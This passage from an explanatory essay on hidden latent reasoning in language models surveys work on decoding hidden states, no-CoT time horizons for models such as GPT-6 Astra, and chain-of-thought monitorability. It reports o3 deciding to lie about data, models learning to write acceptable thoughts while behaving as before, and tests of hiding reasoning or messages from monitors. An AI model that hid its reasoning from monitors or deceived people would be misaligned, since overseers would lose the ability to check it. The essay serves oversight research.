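Latent reasoning would be less of a problem for human readers if they could translate it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried this on the arithmetic problems, where the hidden steps affected the answers. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected working is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

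The researchers compared each hidden state with every entry in the model's vocabulary and kept the ten closest matches. They then worked backwards from the answer. For a result of 70, for example, they looked for 30 and 40 among the matches at earlier steps, and continued until they had found the whole calculation. For Carmen's problem, they found 30, 40 and 70 in the right order. The search found a complete correct calculation for 65% to 93% of the problems the models got right, depending on the model and whether the search could also use numbers from the question.

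It worked much less well on wrong answers. In an earlier version of the paper, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the expected calculation in 71% to 93% of correct answers but only 24% to 36% of incorrect ones. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a model that makes a mistake may never have done the correct calculation. The researchers therefore developed a method that can be used without knowing the solution in advance. It proposes a step that a hidden state might contain, changes the numbers in the question, and checks whether the hidden state changes to match. If Carmen had solved 4 crosswords, for example, the 30 should become 40. This produced a verified explanation for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones. A failed translation is therefore a warning that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't show what went wrong.

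These models may be readable because of how they learned. Coconut's training replaced written steps with hidden ones, and CODI's matched its hidden states to those of a model writing out its steps. Without written solutions to imitate, a network would be under less pressure to keep its intermediate results close to words. Huginn, which learned to loop without such guidance, appears harder to read. A 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, summarised by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, applied similar translation methods to Huginn and found evidence against the idea that it works through a problem in the orderly steps of a chain of thought. The translations also became less meaningful as the number of loops increased.

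## Engineering reasons for keeping reasoning in text

Reasoning in text is easier for people to read than hidden reasoning. It also makes a model easier to train and use, and those advantages would remain even if nobody read the chain of thought.

### Training on every token at once

Suppose a transformer with 94 layers is training on a text of 1,000 tokens. The software has the whole text before it starts, so it can process all 1,000 tokens in parallel, one layer at a time, and get through all 94 layers in a single pass.

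If each token's input also includes the hidden state that the previous token produced at the top of the network, the second token can't enter the first layer until the first token has left the last one. The same text then takes 1,000 passes in a row, or 94,000 layers. The total arithmetic is about the same, and a lab can keep its chips busy by processing many texts at once, but each update to the model takes far longer. Training also has to trace errors back through all 1,000 passes. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) attributes to this burden the six-step limit on hidden reasoning in Coconut, which feeds hidden states back in place of words.

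Wang and colleagues found a shortcut for their full-bandwidth transformer. The network first processes the text as usual. On the second pass, it processes the whole text again in parallel, with every token also receiving the hidden state its left-hand neighbour had at the end of the first pass. An exact result would take 1,000 passes, but the hidden states almost stop changing after three, and the researchers don't know why. A model trained with only one or two passes became unstable when the feedback ran for longer, but using three passes in 3% of the training batches fixed the problem.

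Each extra pass moves hidden information only one token further, so three passes train the feedback over just two steps. Using so few passes keeps the compute manageable, but it doesn't show that a model could learn a hidden calculation 1,000 steps long.

Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of a similar shortcut in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*. Most of their training updates used two passes and the rest used one, which raised the computation per token by 20–27%. They compared each model with an ordinary transformer of the same size that used the same computation to reread its training text. With a budget of two readings, feedback needed 8% more computation than rereading to reach the same accuracy when there was little text for the size of the model, and 44–48% less when there was plenty.

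However, their fitted curves imply that an ordinary transformer 20–27% larger would perform slightly better with the same training computation. The larger model would cost more to run, so feedback could still suit a lab that wants a small model. The largest model they trained had only 778 million parameters.

Looping avoids most of the problem. A looped transformer repeats its layers for each token without waiting for the previous token to finish, so it can still process all 1,000 tokens in parallel. Running the 94 layers twice takes 188 sequential layer steps, compared with 94,000 for exact token-to-token feedback. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka contrasts looping with recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a hidden state forward. Keeping training parallel is a good reason to avoid that kind of recurrence,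 but a much weaker reason to avoid looping.

### When reinforcement learning takes a larger share

Parallel training only works on text that already exists. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own attempts, and a 1,000-step attempt takes 1,000 sequential forward passes whether the steps are words or hidden states. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that recurrent designs therefore become more practical as labs spend more of their computation on reinforcement learning, and raises the question of whether OpenAI has passed the point at which they are worth using.

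Suppose a lab spends 90 days on pretraining and 10 on reinforcement learning. If hidden feedback makes pretraining 25% slower and leaves the rest unchanged, the total rises from 100 days to 122.5. If the lab instead splits the 100 days equally between the two stages, the same slowdown raises the total to only 112.5.

But if exact recurrence made pretraining even 100 times slower, those 50 days would become 5,000. A larger share of reinforcement learning reduces the extra compute the shortcuts need, but exact recurrence would still need too much. A lab can also delay the extra compute, as Wang and colleagues did by training their model as an ordinary transformer for roughly the first three-quarters of the run.

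### The head start from human writing

Human writing contains worked solutions that a model can learn to imitate before reinforcement learning begins. Models that reason in hidden states can learn from the same text, as all the looped models did, but the text contains no examples of good hidden steps to copy.

Coconut made up for this by replacing written steps in gradual stages. Without these stages, its score on ProntoQA, another logic test, fell from 99.8% to 52.4%. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, argue that such a failure is unavoidable, because an untrained model's hidden states are too unlike the ones that lead to correct answers. Their proof covers Coconut's kind of training, so other methods might still avoid the problem.

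One way to train hidden reasoning steps in parallel is to build them from written ones. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) divided written solutions into short groups of tokens and averaged the vectors in each group. Each average became one hidden step. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) also gets parallel training by using written reasoning as the target. Both methods are fast because a person or another model has already written out the reasoning.

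Yerram and colleagues compared their method with CODI, which has to generate its hidden steps in order during training. Both methods were fairly close to ordinary chain of thought in accuracy when the written solutions were short, at about 25 or 62 tokens. With more realistic solutions, averaging about 350 tokens, the better method was only about 40% as accurate as written reasoning. Today's reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, which is a strong reason for caution about results from short arithmetic problems. However, the models tested had only 1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

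### Giving reinforcement learning something to compare

GRPO can only learn from attempts that differ. Written attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random, but Coconut's hidden steps have no such randomness. If Coconut receives the same question 16 times, it goes through the same hidden states each time, so there is no better line of reasoning to reward.

*Multiplex Thinking* (2026) describes the same difficulty in "soft thinking", a method that feeds a blend of possible next words back into the model. If the model gives "add" a probability of 60% and "multiply" 40%, the next input is a 60:40 mixture of their vectors. This keeps both options open, but the same probabilities always produce the same mixture.

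Butt and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the blend. The noise makes the attempts differ and lets the algorithm calculate how probable each one was, which it needs to adjust the model. A vector close to the original blend is more probable than one far away. The team trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on chains of hundreds of blended tokens, using almost no extra computation and no written solutions to imitate.

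The new models did about as well as ones trained on ordinary tokens when given one attempt per problem, and were more likely on average to get at least one answer right when given 32. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses a different kind of noise and reports better results than reinforcement learning with ordinary tokens. The lack of variety is therefore a fixable problem with early methods.

However, Butt and colleagues got their best results by training with blends and then having the finished model reason in ordinary words. Their models had also learned the meanings of the blended vectors from text. The experiment is good evidence that hidden steps can be useful in training, but weaker evidence that a finished model should use them. Looped models avoid the issue because they still choose a word after each set of loops.

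### Rounding off small errors

Choosing a token can also correct small errors. Suppose a model is tracking the five cups and its hidden state is slightly wrong, but the most probable next token is still the right one. The model writes the correct arrangement, and the next step starts from an exact symbol. In a purely hidden chain, the slightly wrong state becomes the next input.

Zou and colleagues describe how such errors might grow. If each step adds a fresh error of the same typical size and multiplies the existing error by L, the expected squared error after M steps is

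(1 − L²ᴹ) ÷ (1 − L²) × the squared error added by one step.

When L is 1, the errors add up, and the total after 1,000 steps is 1,000 times the squared error from a single step. When L is 1.01, the total is about 22 billion times the single-step squared error, but when L is 0.9, it levels off at about 5.3 times. Long hidden chains therefore need not fail if training keeps the steps from magnifying errors.

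The proof that rounding to tokens makes text immune to errors covers only errors too small to change which token the model writes. A larger error produces a wrong token, which every later step then uses as an exact result. Choosing a token also doesn't remove every trace of an error, because attention lets later tokens use the hidden states of earlier ones.

Experimental results differ on how much this matters. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) added noise to the hidden states of a 1-billion-parameter model solving GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell more with Coconut than with a method that mixed hidden steps with occasional written ones. Numbers made up a much larger share of the mixed method's written text than of a normal chain of thought, which makes sense if exact values most need protecting.

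*JEPA-Reasoner* (2025) tested a design that keeps its hidden states at a standard scale and uses a separate component to write the text. Under the strongest noise, its accuracy fell only from 45.9% to 44.7%, and Coconut's fell from 37.4% to 36.3%. Wang and colleagues also kept their feedback stable for 1,000 passes, although their model wrote a word at every step. Rounding probably helps with long, exact calculations, but these results don't support the claim that hidden states inevitably degrade into noise.

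### Tools, notes and other models

A model that searches the web, runs a program or asks someone for information has to send a message the recipient can interpret. Pachocki writes that models increasingly mix reasoning with using tools and communicating with people and other AIs. Text works for all of these, and a different model can read it later. A hidden state is useful mainly to the network that produced it, because another network will usually represent the same idea with different numbers.

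This is a strong reason for a model to use text when it interacts with the outside world, but not for every step in between. A model could work out in its hidden states which program to run, then write only the program. For private notes, text may even be a handicap. The online post *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* compares a model that relies on written notes to a person with short-term memory loss who must keep writing thoughts down to make any progress.

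Copies of the same model could also exchange hidden states directly. Some people have speculated that this would be easier for large teams of agents than communicating in English. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* raises this as a possible motive for Astra's reported design, but says it is unclear why looping in particular would help agents work together.

### Whether labs will move away from text

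Several of these advantages come from using a fixed set of symbols, which needn't be words. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) proposes turning hidden states into a set of special tokens that are not ordinary text. Even without readable reasoning, a lab could train such a model by next-token prediction, reward its individual steps and limit the build-up of errors.

Text seems to have an advantage over present alternatives in parallel training and varied attempts, but researchers already have partial substitutes for both. The need for exact intermediate results will probably last, but special tokens could meet it as well as words. The best reasons for using human language in particular are the archive of human writing and the tools and people that use it. The archive will remain, but it will matter less if models learn more from their own attempts. The need to communicate will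 last longest, but it only requires text where a model exchanges information with tools or people.

Labs also have a theoretical reason to keep working on hidden reasoning. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) proves that hidden reasoning can carry out parallel computation more efficiently than written steps. Butt and colleagues cite a related proof that, when finding a route through a network, the number of hidden steps grows in proportion to the number of points, while the number of written steps grows with its square. For 1,000 points, that could mean thousands of hidden steps compared with millions of written ones.

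Some observers expect labs to go much further than Astra's reported looping. *What is neuralese?* calls it an obvious intermediate step towards fully hidden reasoning and questions why companies would stop there. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several safety experts expect other companies to copy and extend the technique, at a time when many businesses are complaining about the cost of the best models. Ryan Greenblatt worries that OpenAI may have set the number of loops low for now and could easily increase it.

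*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* is more doubtful. Its author guesses that Astra uses three or four loops, and notes that Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion parameters, uses only two. Claude Fable produced the essay's survey of the research, and the essay's author had not read most of the papers. But the essay agrees with the experience of Nanbeige's developers and with *SMELT*, which both settled on two passes. If more loops continue to bring little benefit, competition alone won't push labs towards hundreds of them.

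Forecasts of whether AIs will keep reasoning in text also depend on how that is defined. The researcher Fabien Roger counts an AI as relying mainly on text unless it can perform more than 100,000 operations in a row without putting the information into words. He estimates that one forward pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, involves about 400, so a similar model could loop 250 times for every word and still count as relying mainly on text. In 2025, a prediction market using his definition gave a 47% chance that the first AIs to transform society would do so.

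## How much frontier models can now do without written steps

A trained network may use only a small part of the depth it has available between words. Researchers test how much it uses by giving it problems and making it answer immediately. Its no-CoT capability is what it can do under this restriction.

A percentage score depends on the difficulty of the test, so researchers often convert it into human working time. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the time a person would typically need for tasks that the model solves half the time without writing any steps. The model itself may answer in a second, even if its horizon is three minutes.

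### Measuring the horizon

In *Think Fast: Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how much 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), could do without written reasoning. They used 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge, software tool use, and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. Some questions required a single-token answer, while others required a longer answer or several turns. The researchers used prompts and output format restrictions to stop the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

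The human times are for a person with paper, a pencil and a calculator but no language model. The team had recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, it showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of real times and asked for estimates.

The researchers then fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from success on short tasks to failure on long ones. It is equivalent to

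chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose h is 3 minutes and k is 0.5. The model would then solve 67% of tasks that take a person 45 seconds and 33% of those that take 12 minutes.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). Ward and colleagues projected that the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The doubling time stayed roughly the same when they left out any single model or used only questions with measured human times, so it doesn't depend heavily on Claude's estimates.

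They also measured difficulty in reasoning tokens instead of human times. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini tried each question eight times, and they recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. On this scale, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, meaning it could immediately answer about half of the questions for which o3-mini had to write about that many. The horizon had doubled every 437 days.

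These figures partly reflect memory, because some of the questions ask for facts. They may also understate what models can do, because answering instantly is an unusual task for a model trained to reason at length, and a better prompt might improve the results.

### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a few months after the study's data ended. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test of Astra on 37 of the *Think Fast* benchmarks. The paper's rough estimate of Astra's time horizon is 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. If the estimate is right, Astra passed the level projected for 2028 more than a year early.

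Without written steps, GPT-5.5 solved 39% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and Astra solved 77%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC-AGI-1 test of abstract patterns, GPT-5.5 scored 1% and Astra scored 55%. On a test of following a chain of linked entries, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%, even on chains of ten links.

Other scores changed much less. Sudoku rose from 25% to 31% and crosswords from 14% to 24%. Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on three tests and 13 points worse on a fourth, which involved spotting attempts to poison training data. The average gain across all 37 tests was 19.5 percentage points, and the median was 12.

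The test conditions differed. The testers ran Astra at its low reasoning setting with a new prompt telling it to answer from immediate recall, while GPT-5.5 had its reasoning turned off. They also took one answer per question from Astra and eight from GPT-5.5. The testers didn't think these differences mattered much, and a change of prompt is unlikely to explain gains as large as 40 or 50 points.

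The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, made a separate measurement using only competition mathematics. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI put Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes and that of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, at 3.6 minutes. That is more than an eightfold increase, or about three doublings, which would take about three years at the rate in *Think Fast*.

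### Why the estimate for Astra is so rough

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks. Scores that close to the maximum can show that a model's horizon is long, but not how long. The suite also has few tasks that take people many hours, so there are few failures on long tasks and the fitted curve becomes almost flat.

On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the best-fitting curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. It also implies that Astra would immediately solve about 27% of tasks that take a person 96 hours. That is hard to believe, because Astra solves only 15% of KenKen puzzles (number puzzles similar to Sudoku). The testers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This reduced the horizon to about 19 minutes and the implied success rate at 96 hours to about 4%.

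The result depends heavily on the number of imaginary benchmarks added. The table gives the median estimate from resampling the data thousands of times, which can differ from the estimate given by the best-fitting curve.

| Imaginary tests added, all scored as zero | Astra's horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| One, with 32-hour tasks | 1.6 hours | 11 minutes to 219 hours |
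| Three, with tasks of 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Twenty, starting at 1 hour | 13 minutes | 6 to 28 minutes |

One reader objected that the zeros contradicted the curve fitted to the real data, and asked what other evidence supported them. The testers replied that a curve fitted mostly to finished tests predicts very little, and that any reasonable collection of tests would have included some very long tasks that Astra could not do at once. The second point is sensible and justifies adding some zeros, but it doesn't show how many to add.

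Leaving out the finished tests instead gave a horizon of 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards the tests where Astra did best. A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks. Separate curves for the 16 benchmarks that could support one gave horizons from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage from an agent's actions, and the middle of that range was only a few minutes.

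GPT-5.5's figure is uncertain too, with a 95% interval from under a minute to 62 minutes, which covers the whole range given for Astra. The combined horizons are therefore weak evidence of how much Astra improved. The scores on individual tests are better evidence that the improvement was large.

Competition mathematics gives the most reliable horizon, because Astra failed enough of those problems for the testers to fit a curve without any imaginary tests. The median estimate was 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41, which includes AISI's figure of 30.9 minutes. However, AISI warned that contamination might have inflated its estimate, because Astra might have seen some of the problems or their solutions during training. The same could be true of other well-known tests in the suite, such as GPQA Diamond, which has been public for years. Contamination would affect this measure more than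 most, because a model that has memorised an answer can give it without written or hidden reasoning.

The 50% threshold also makes Astra's instant answers sound more useful than they are. At an 80% threshold, the task length is only about a minute and a half with the imaginary tests and one minute without them. Leaving out those tests changes this figure little because it depends mostly on short tasks, and the suite has plenty of them.

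### The reports about Astra's architecture

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* attributed part of the model's improvement to recurrent depth, also called looping. The article warned that the technique would make less of the thinking visible in Astra and similar models. The extra depth would be an obvious explanation for the rise in no-CoT scores.

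Pachocki called the reporting "confused". He said the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which leaves open whether Astra loops its layers. Raschka points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit the description equally well. Pachocki also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture.

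His figure rules out the most dramatic reading of the story, that Astra runs hundreds of loops and does most of its reasoning out of sight. But a factor of two could still matter. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with small transformers, about 4.8 extra layers doubled the number of rearrangements a network could track. If that trend continued, going from 24 layers to 48 would multiply the number by 32. Astra's layers are also used for many other things, so the calculation doesn't apply to it directly, but it shows that a modest increase in depth can have a large effect on some tasks.

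GPT-4 is also an awkward baseline for comparing depth, because the jump in no-CoT scores came between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. If Sol had half GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. OpenAI has not published the depth of Sol or Astra.

Raschka thinks that Astra probably uses looping, but that it explains little of the model's success, which he attributes mainly to better training methods and data. He thinks The Information overestimated looping's contribution. He also doubts that Astra's shorter chains of thought are a sign of hidden reasoning. Astra writes fewer tokens than Sol at the same accuracy, but a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct, just as a well-prepared student uses less scratch paper in an exam. Sol's smaller sibling, GPT-5.6 Luna, writes about 80%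 more tokens than Sol for similar results, and he isn't strongly concerned that Sol's shorter output makes it much harder to interpret.

This is a good argument that shorter chains don't require a special architecture. It is less decisive about no-CoT scores, which measure what a model can do without any written steps. Looping produced modest savings in the *SMELT* experiments, which gives Raschka some support. But those experiments held computation per token equal, so they can't show how much a deeper model that uses more computation per token would gain on problems with many dependent steps.

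The pattern of Astra's gains also leaves it unclear whether they came from extra depth or better training. Many of the largest gains were on tasks that require several steps in a row, which extra depth would explain. But better training could have produced the same result by teaching the model to use its existing depth more fully. And Astra's Sudoku score rose by only six points, although small looped networks trained on Sudoku do very well at it. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to compare versions of Astra with the same training and different depths.

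### OpenAI's study of what raises no-CoT capability

In November, OpenAI gave a more general answer in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), on which Pachocki was a senior author. The paper examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models affect monitorability. It tracked two properties that the researchers considered imperfect signs of how well a monitor could follow a model: no-CoT capability and controllability, meaning how well a model can control what appears in its chain of thought.

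Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved no-CoT reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase controllability. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Together, these findings have made no-CoT capability a safety concern as well as a technical one.

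OpenAI measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. After each token, the software records the probability that the model had given to the token that actually came next. The training loss is the average of −ln(probability), and

perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8. The losses are 0.69 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this measure doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning.

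Lower perplexity should go with stronger no-CoT reasoning because a model has to predict each token in a single forward pass during pretraining, and human text often leaves out the working. If a document states that the product of 17 and 24 is 408, the model can predict "408" confidently only if it remembers the product or calculates it in its hidden states. Training on unexplained results like this one therefore gives the model practice at reasoning without written steps.

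In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous draganover (2026) compiled evidence that, across models, lower perplexity is strongly correlated with better reasoning without written steps. Some correlation is expected, since both measure what a model can work out before it writes the next token. But most text contains no calculation, and a model could lower its perplexity just by learning more facts or imitating style better, so it is informative that reasoning improves as well. The correlation can't show which part of pretraining is responsible, because models with lower perplexity usually differ in size, data and training method all at once.

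The finding about architecture is compatible with both sides of the dispute over Astra. Pretraining may account for most of the rise in no-CoT scores, as Pachocki and Raschka suggest, and design changes may add to it, as The Information reported. The study's conclusion is general and doesn't establish which design Astra uses. In December, draganover still wrote that Astra was "reportedly" a looped transformer.

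Later disclosures have concerned pretraining more than architecture. In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's. Loss has fallen at both companies. If the relationship OpenAI found between loss and the ability to answer without written steps also holds for Anthropic's models, they are probably getting better at this too. draganover wants every leading lab to publish its no-CoT time horizons alongside its perplexities, as OpenAI has done. Readers would then have a direct measurement of this ability and wouldn't need to infer it from loss.

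### Whether written steps are becoming less necessary

For any particular problem, better pretraining makes written steps less necessary. Frontier models can now immediately answer questions that once took o3-mini 1,500 tokens of working. But labs and their customers keep giving models new problems, and until spring 2026 the range of tasks that models could do with written steps was growing faster than the range they could do without.

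METR had earlier measured time horizons on software tasks where models could reason in writing and use tools, and found that they doubled every 182 days. Ward and colleagues compare this with the 373 days they found for models without written steps. At those rates, the horizon grows about 16-fold in two years with written steps and about 4-fold without them. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most progress since then has come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning within a forward pass. The two studies used different tasks, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that written steps became more valuable even as models needed them less for easy problems.

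OpenAI's study offers a possible reason. From o1 onwards, labs put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, which mainly teaches a model to use a long chain of thought well. If no-CoT reasoning depends mostly on pretraining and architecture, it would have improved more slowly in those years and faster once labs improved their pretraining again. OpenAI credited Astra partly to large investments in pretraining, which fits this account. But Astra is only one model, and an eightfold rise between two releases doesn't establish a new trend.

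Astra still needs written steps for some problems. According to Raschka, it doesn't necessarily use fewer tokens than Sol across its effort settings, so some of the tokens it saves at a given accuracy go toward solving more problems. For one safety test, OpenAI needed mathematics problems that Astra could solve only by writing out steps, and it chose ones that took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could not complete them while hiding its reasoning from a monitor. Even on problems that would take a person only a few minutes, written steps still help a user who wants correct answers more than half the time.

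Better pretraining alone won't remove the need for written steps, because it doesn't add layers to the network. But it can teach a network to use its existing layers better, and trained networks still do far less than their depth allows in theory. Models can therefore keep getting better at solving harder problems without written steps for some time, even if their architecture doesn't change.

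## Whether human legibility explains the labs' choices

As models learn to do more without written steps, labs have less technical need to keep reasoning in text, so any wish to keep it readable matters more. Human legibility might explain why labs took up reasoning, why they keep it in text, or both. In either case, labs' actions when readable reasoning was inconvenient are better evidence than their statements about it.

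### Why labs started with text

The best evidence that legibility was an early motive comes from OpenAI. Pachocki writes that the company saw the potential of chain-of-thought monitoring "at the same time we developed reasoning models". A person or, more often, another AI model reads the chain for signs of misconduct. The method depends on training that rewards only the result. A model trained that way is not rewarded for leaving a bad intention out of its chain, so the chain may reveal it. Pachocki calls monitoring OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work.

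He describes a benefit that OpenAI noticed while building reasoning models, not a reason for building them. People who care a great deal about readable reasoning tend to attribute it to luck. According to the post announcing Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper, many people in AI safety had expected seven years earlier that advanced AIs would be opaque agents trained by trial and error. Korbak (2025) said "we got lucky" in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT*, a review of how developers train open models, uses the phrase "happy accident". Many of Korbak's co-authors on the 2025 paper, including Pachocki, worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind and were well placed to know if their employers had chosen text for its readability.

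Some researchers did plan to make models' reasoning readable. A commenter in the online discussion of Korbak and colleagues' paper collected statements of this plan from three labs. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* favoured rewarding a model's process over its outcome, partly so that human experts would keep understanding each step. DeepMind researchers argued in 2022 that rewarding only outcomes might produce strategies people couldn't follow. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* made a similar case in 2023. But the reasoning models that came next learned mainly from rewards for final answers.

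Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of the paper's senior authors, replied that the plan had never had wide support. He remembered perhaps 5 to 10 people at his company, out of thousands, who wanted to reward the process for safety reasons. He said many people at OpenAI had opposed doing so, also for safety reasons, because they didn't want training to put pressure on the chain of thought. He would be surprised if the idea was central to Anthropic's thinking.

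These are one researcher's recollections, though another commenter's memory agreed with his. They suggest that safety-minded staff disagreed about how to keep reasoning informative, and that the side favouring outcome rewards could argue its case more easily because those rewards also worked better. DeepSeek gave up rewarding individual steps for purely practical reasons. There is therefore only weak evidence that labs took up reasoning because people could read it. Some of their staff valued readability early on, but the labs would have had good reasons to train in text even if nobody had valued it.

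### Who gets to read the chain

If labs wanted customers to follow the reasoning, they would show it to them. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from the start. It gave several reasons in 2024, which Pachocki has since ranked. He says the main purpose was to protect the chain from "supervision pressure in the long term", and a secondary one was to prevent distillation by competitors.

The main reason for hiding the chain of thought is to keep it readable. If customers could see everything a model wrote while working, some of it would be rude, alarming or legally awkward, and the company would want to train the model to stop. The model might then learn to write acceptable thoughts while behaving much as before. Korbak and colleagues also describe this risk, but they note that users who could read the chain might report problems, and they recommend neither showing nor hiding it. The *FMF Issue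 Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry body, also stops short of recommending that companies publish their chains.

The argument is sensible, but hiding the chain of thought also protects OpenAI from competitors. A lab worried only about competitors distilling its model would hide the chain too, so we can't tell from the decision which motive was stronger. OpenAI's promise not to supervise the chain is more informative, because such a lab would have no reason to make it.

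Other companies also withhold the raw text. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its developer interface gave full access to the reasoning, but had to leave out the Claude 4 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series because they provided only summaries. A summary may suit a customer who wants to know roughly what the model considered, but it is much less useful to an outside researcher, who can't tell what it left out.

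DeepSeek wanted a different kind of legibility, so it rewarded R1 for keeping its chain of thought in one language. If that language was English, a 1,000-word chain with 950 words in English would earn 0.95. The reward slightly reduced performance but made the text more pleasant for readers, including DeepSeek's customers. It also meant training the chain itself, which may make it reveal less. OpenAI tries to avoid such training, at the risk of leaving the chain hard to read.

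### How the text drifts from plain English

Rewarding a model only for right answers does little to encourage clear writing. Korbak and colleagues point out that earlier language models were shaped almost entirely by text that people had written or judged. Reinforcement learning on final answers lacks that influence, and researchers had earlier found that it could move models away from legible English. Guan and colleagues add that length limits push a model to compress its reasoning, and ordinary language is not the most compact way to write it. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was an early example of less legible reasoning.

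Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the testing organisation Apollo Research, has read many raw chains of thought through Apollo's work with OpenAI. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese article about a podcast interview with Schoen, reports that words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" became far more common in the chains as training went on. Schoen estimated that these words kept something close to their English meaning about a third of the time and were otherwise too vague to interpret. "Craft" often seemed to mark the point where the model's private working ended and its answer began. Schoen thought the model develops shorthand, much as people do in notes to themselves, because nothing in training requires the chain to be in standard English.

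Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* discusses a chain of thought that OpenAI's o3 wrote while deciding to lie about scientific data, which included the phrase "synergy customizing illusions". All three words are English, so DeepSeek's reward for using one language would give the phrase a full score. That reward can stop a model switching between English and Chinese, but it can't make the model use words in their usual sense.

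Peculiar wording doesn't necessarily make a chain of thought useless to a monitor. Guan and colleagues argue that if the wording concealed something important, monitors would score worse on the researchers' tests. They tracked two large OpenAI training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, the chains became easier to monitor early in training and then stayed roughly level on average, except for a dip partway through the Codex run. The scores mostly rose and fell with the length of the chain. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning could make models easier to monitor. However, the gain was negligible when the training problems were too hard, and allowing longer contexts in training could reduce it even as performance improved.

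These results make drift look less urgent than the examples suggest, but they depend on who is reading. Guan and colleagues compare the problem to a chain written in French, which is useless to a monitor that doesn't know French. All their monitors were OpenAI models, and they acknowledge that such monitors might be unusually good at reading other OpenAI models. The company's monitors could therefore still understand a private dialect long after people no longer could. The UK's AISI describes using one frontier AI to monitor another as typical practice. A lab doing this needs text that a machine can interpret, and human legibility is useful mainly when people have to check the monitor's verdict or investigate an incident.

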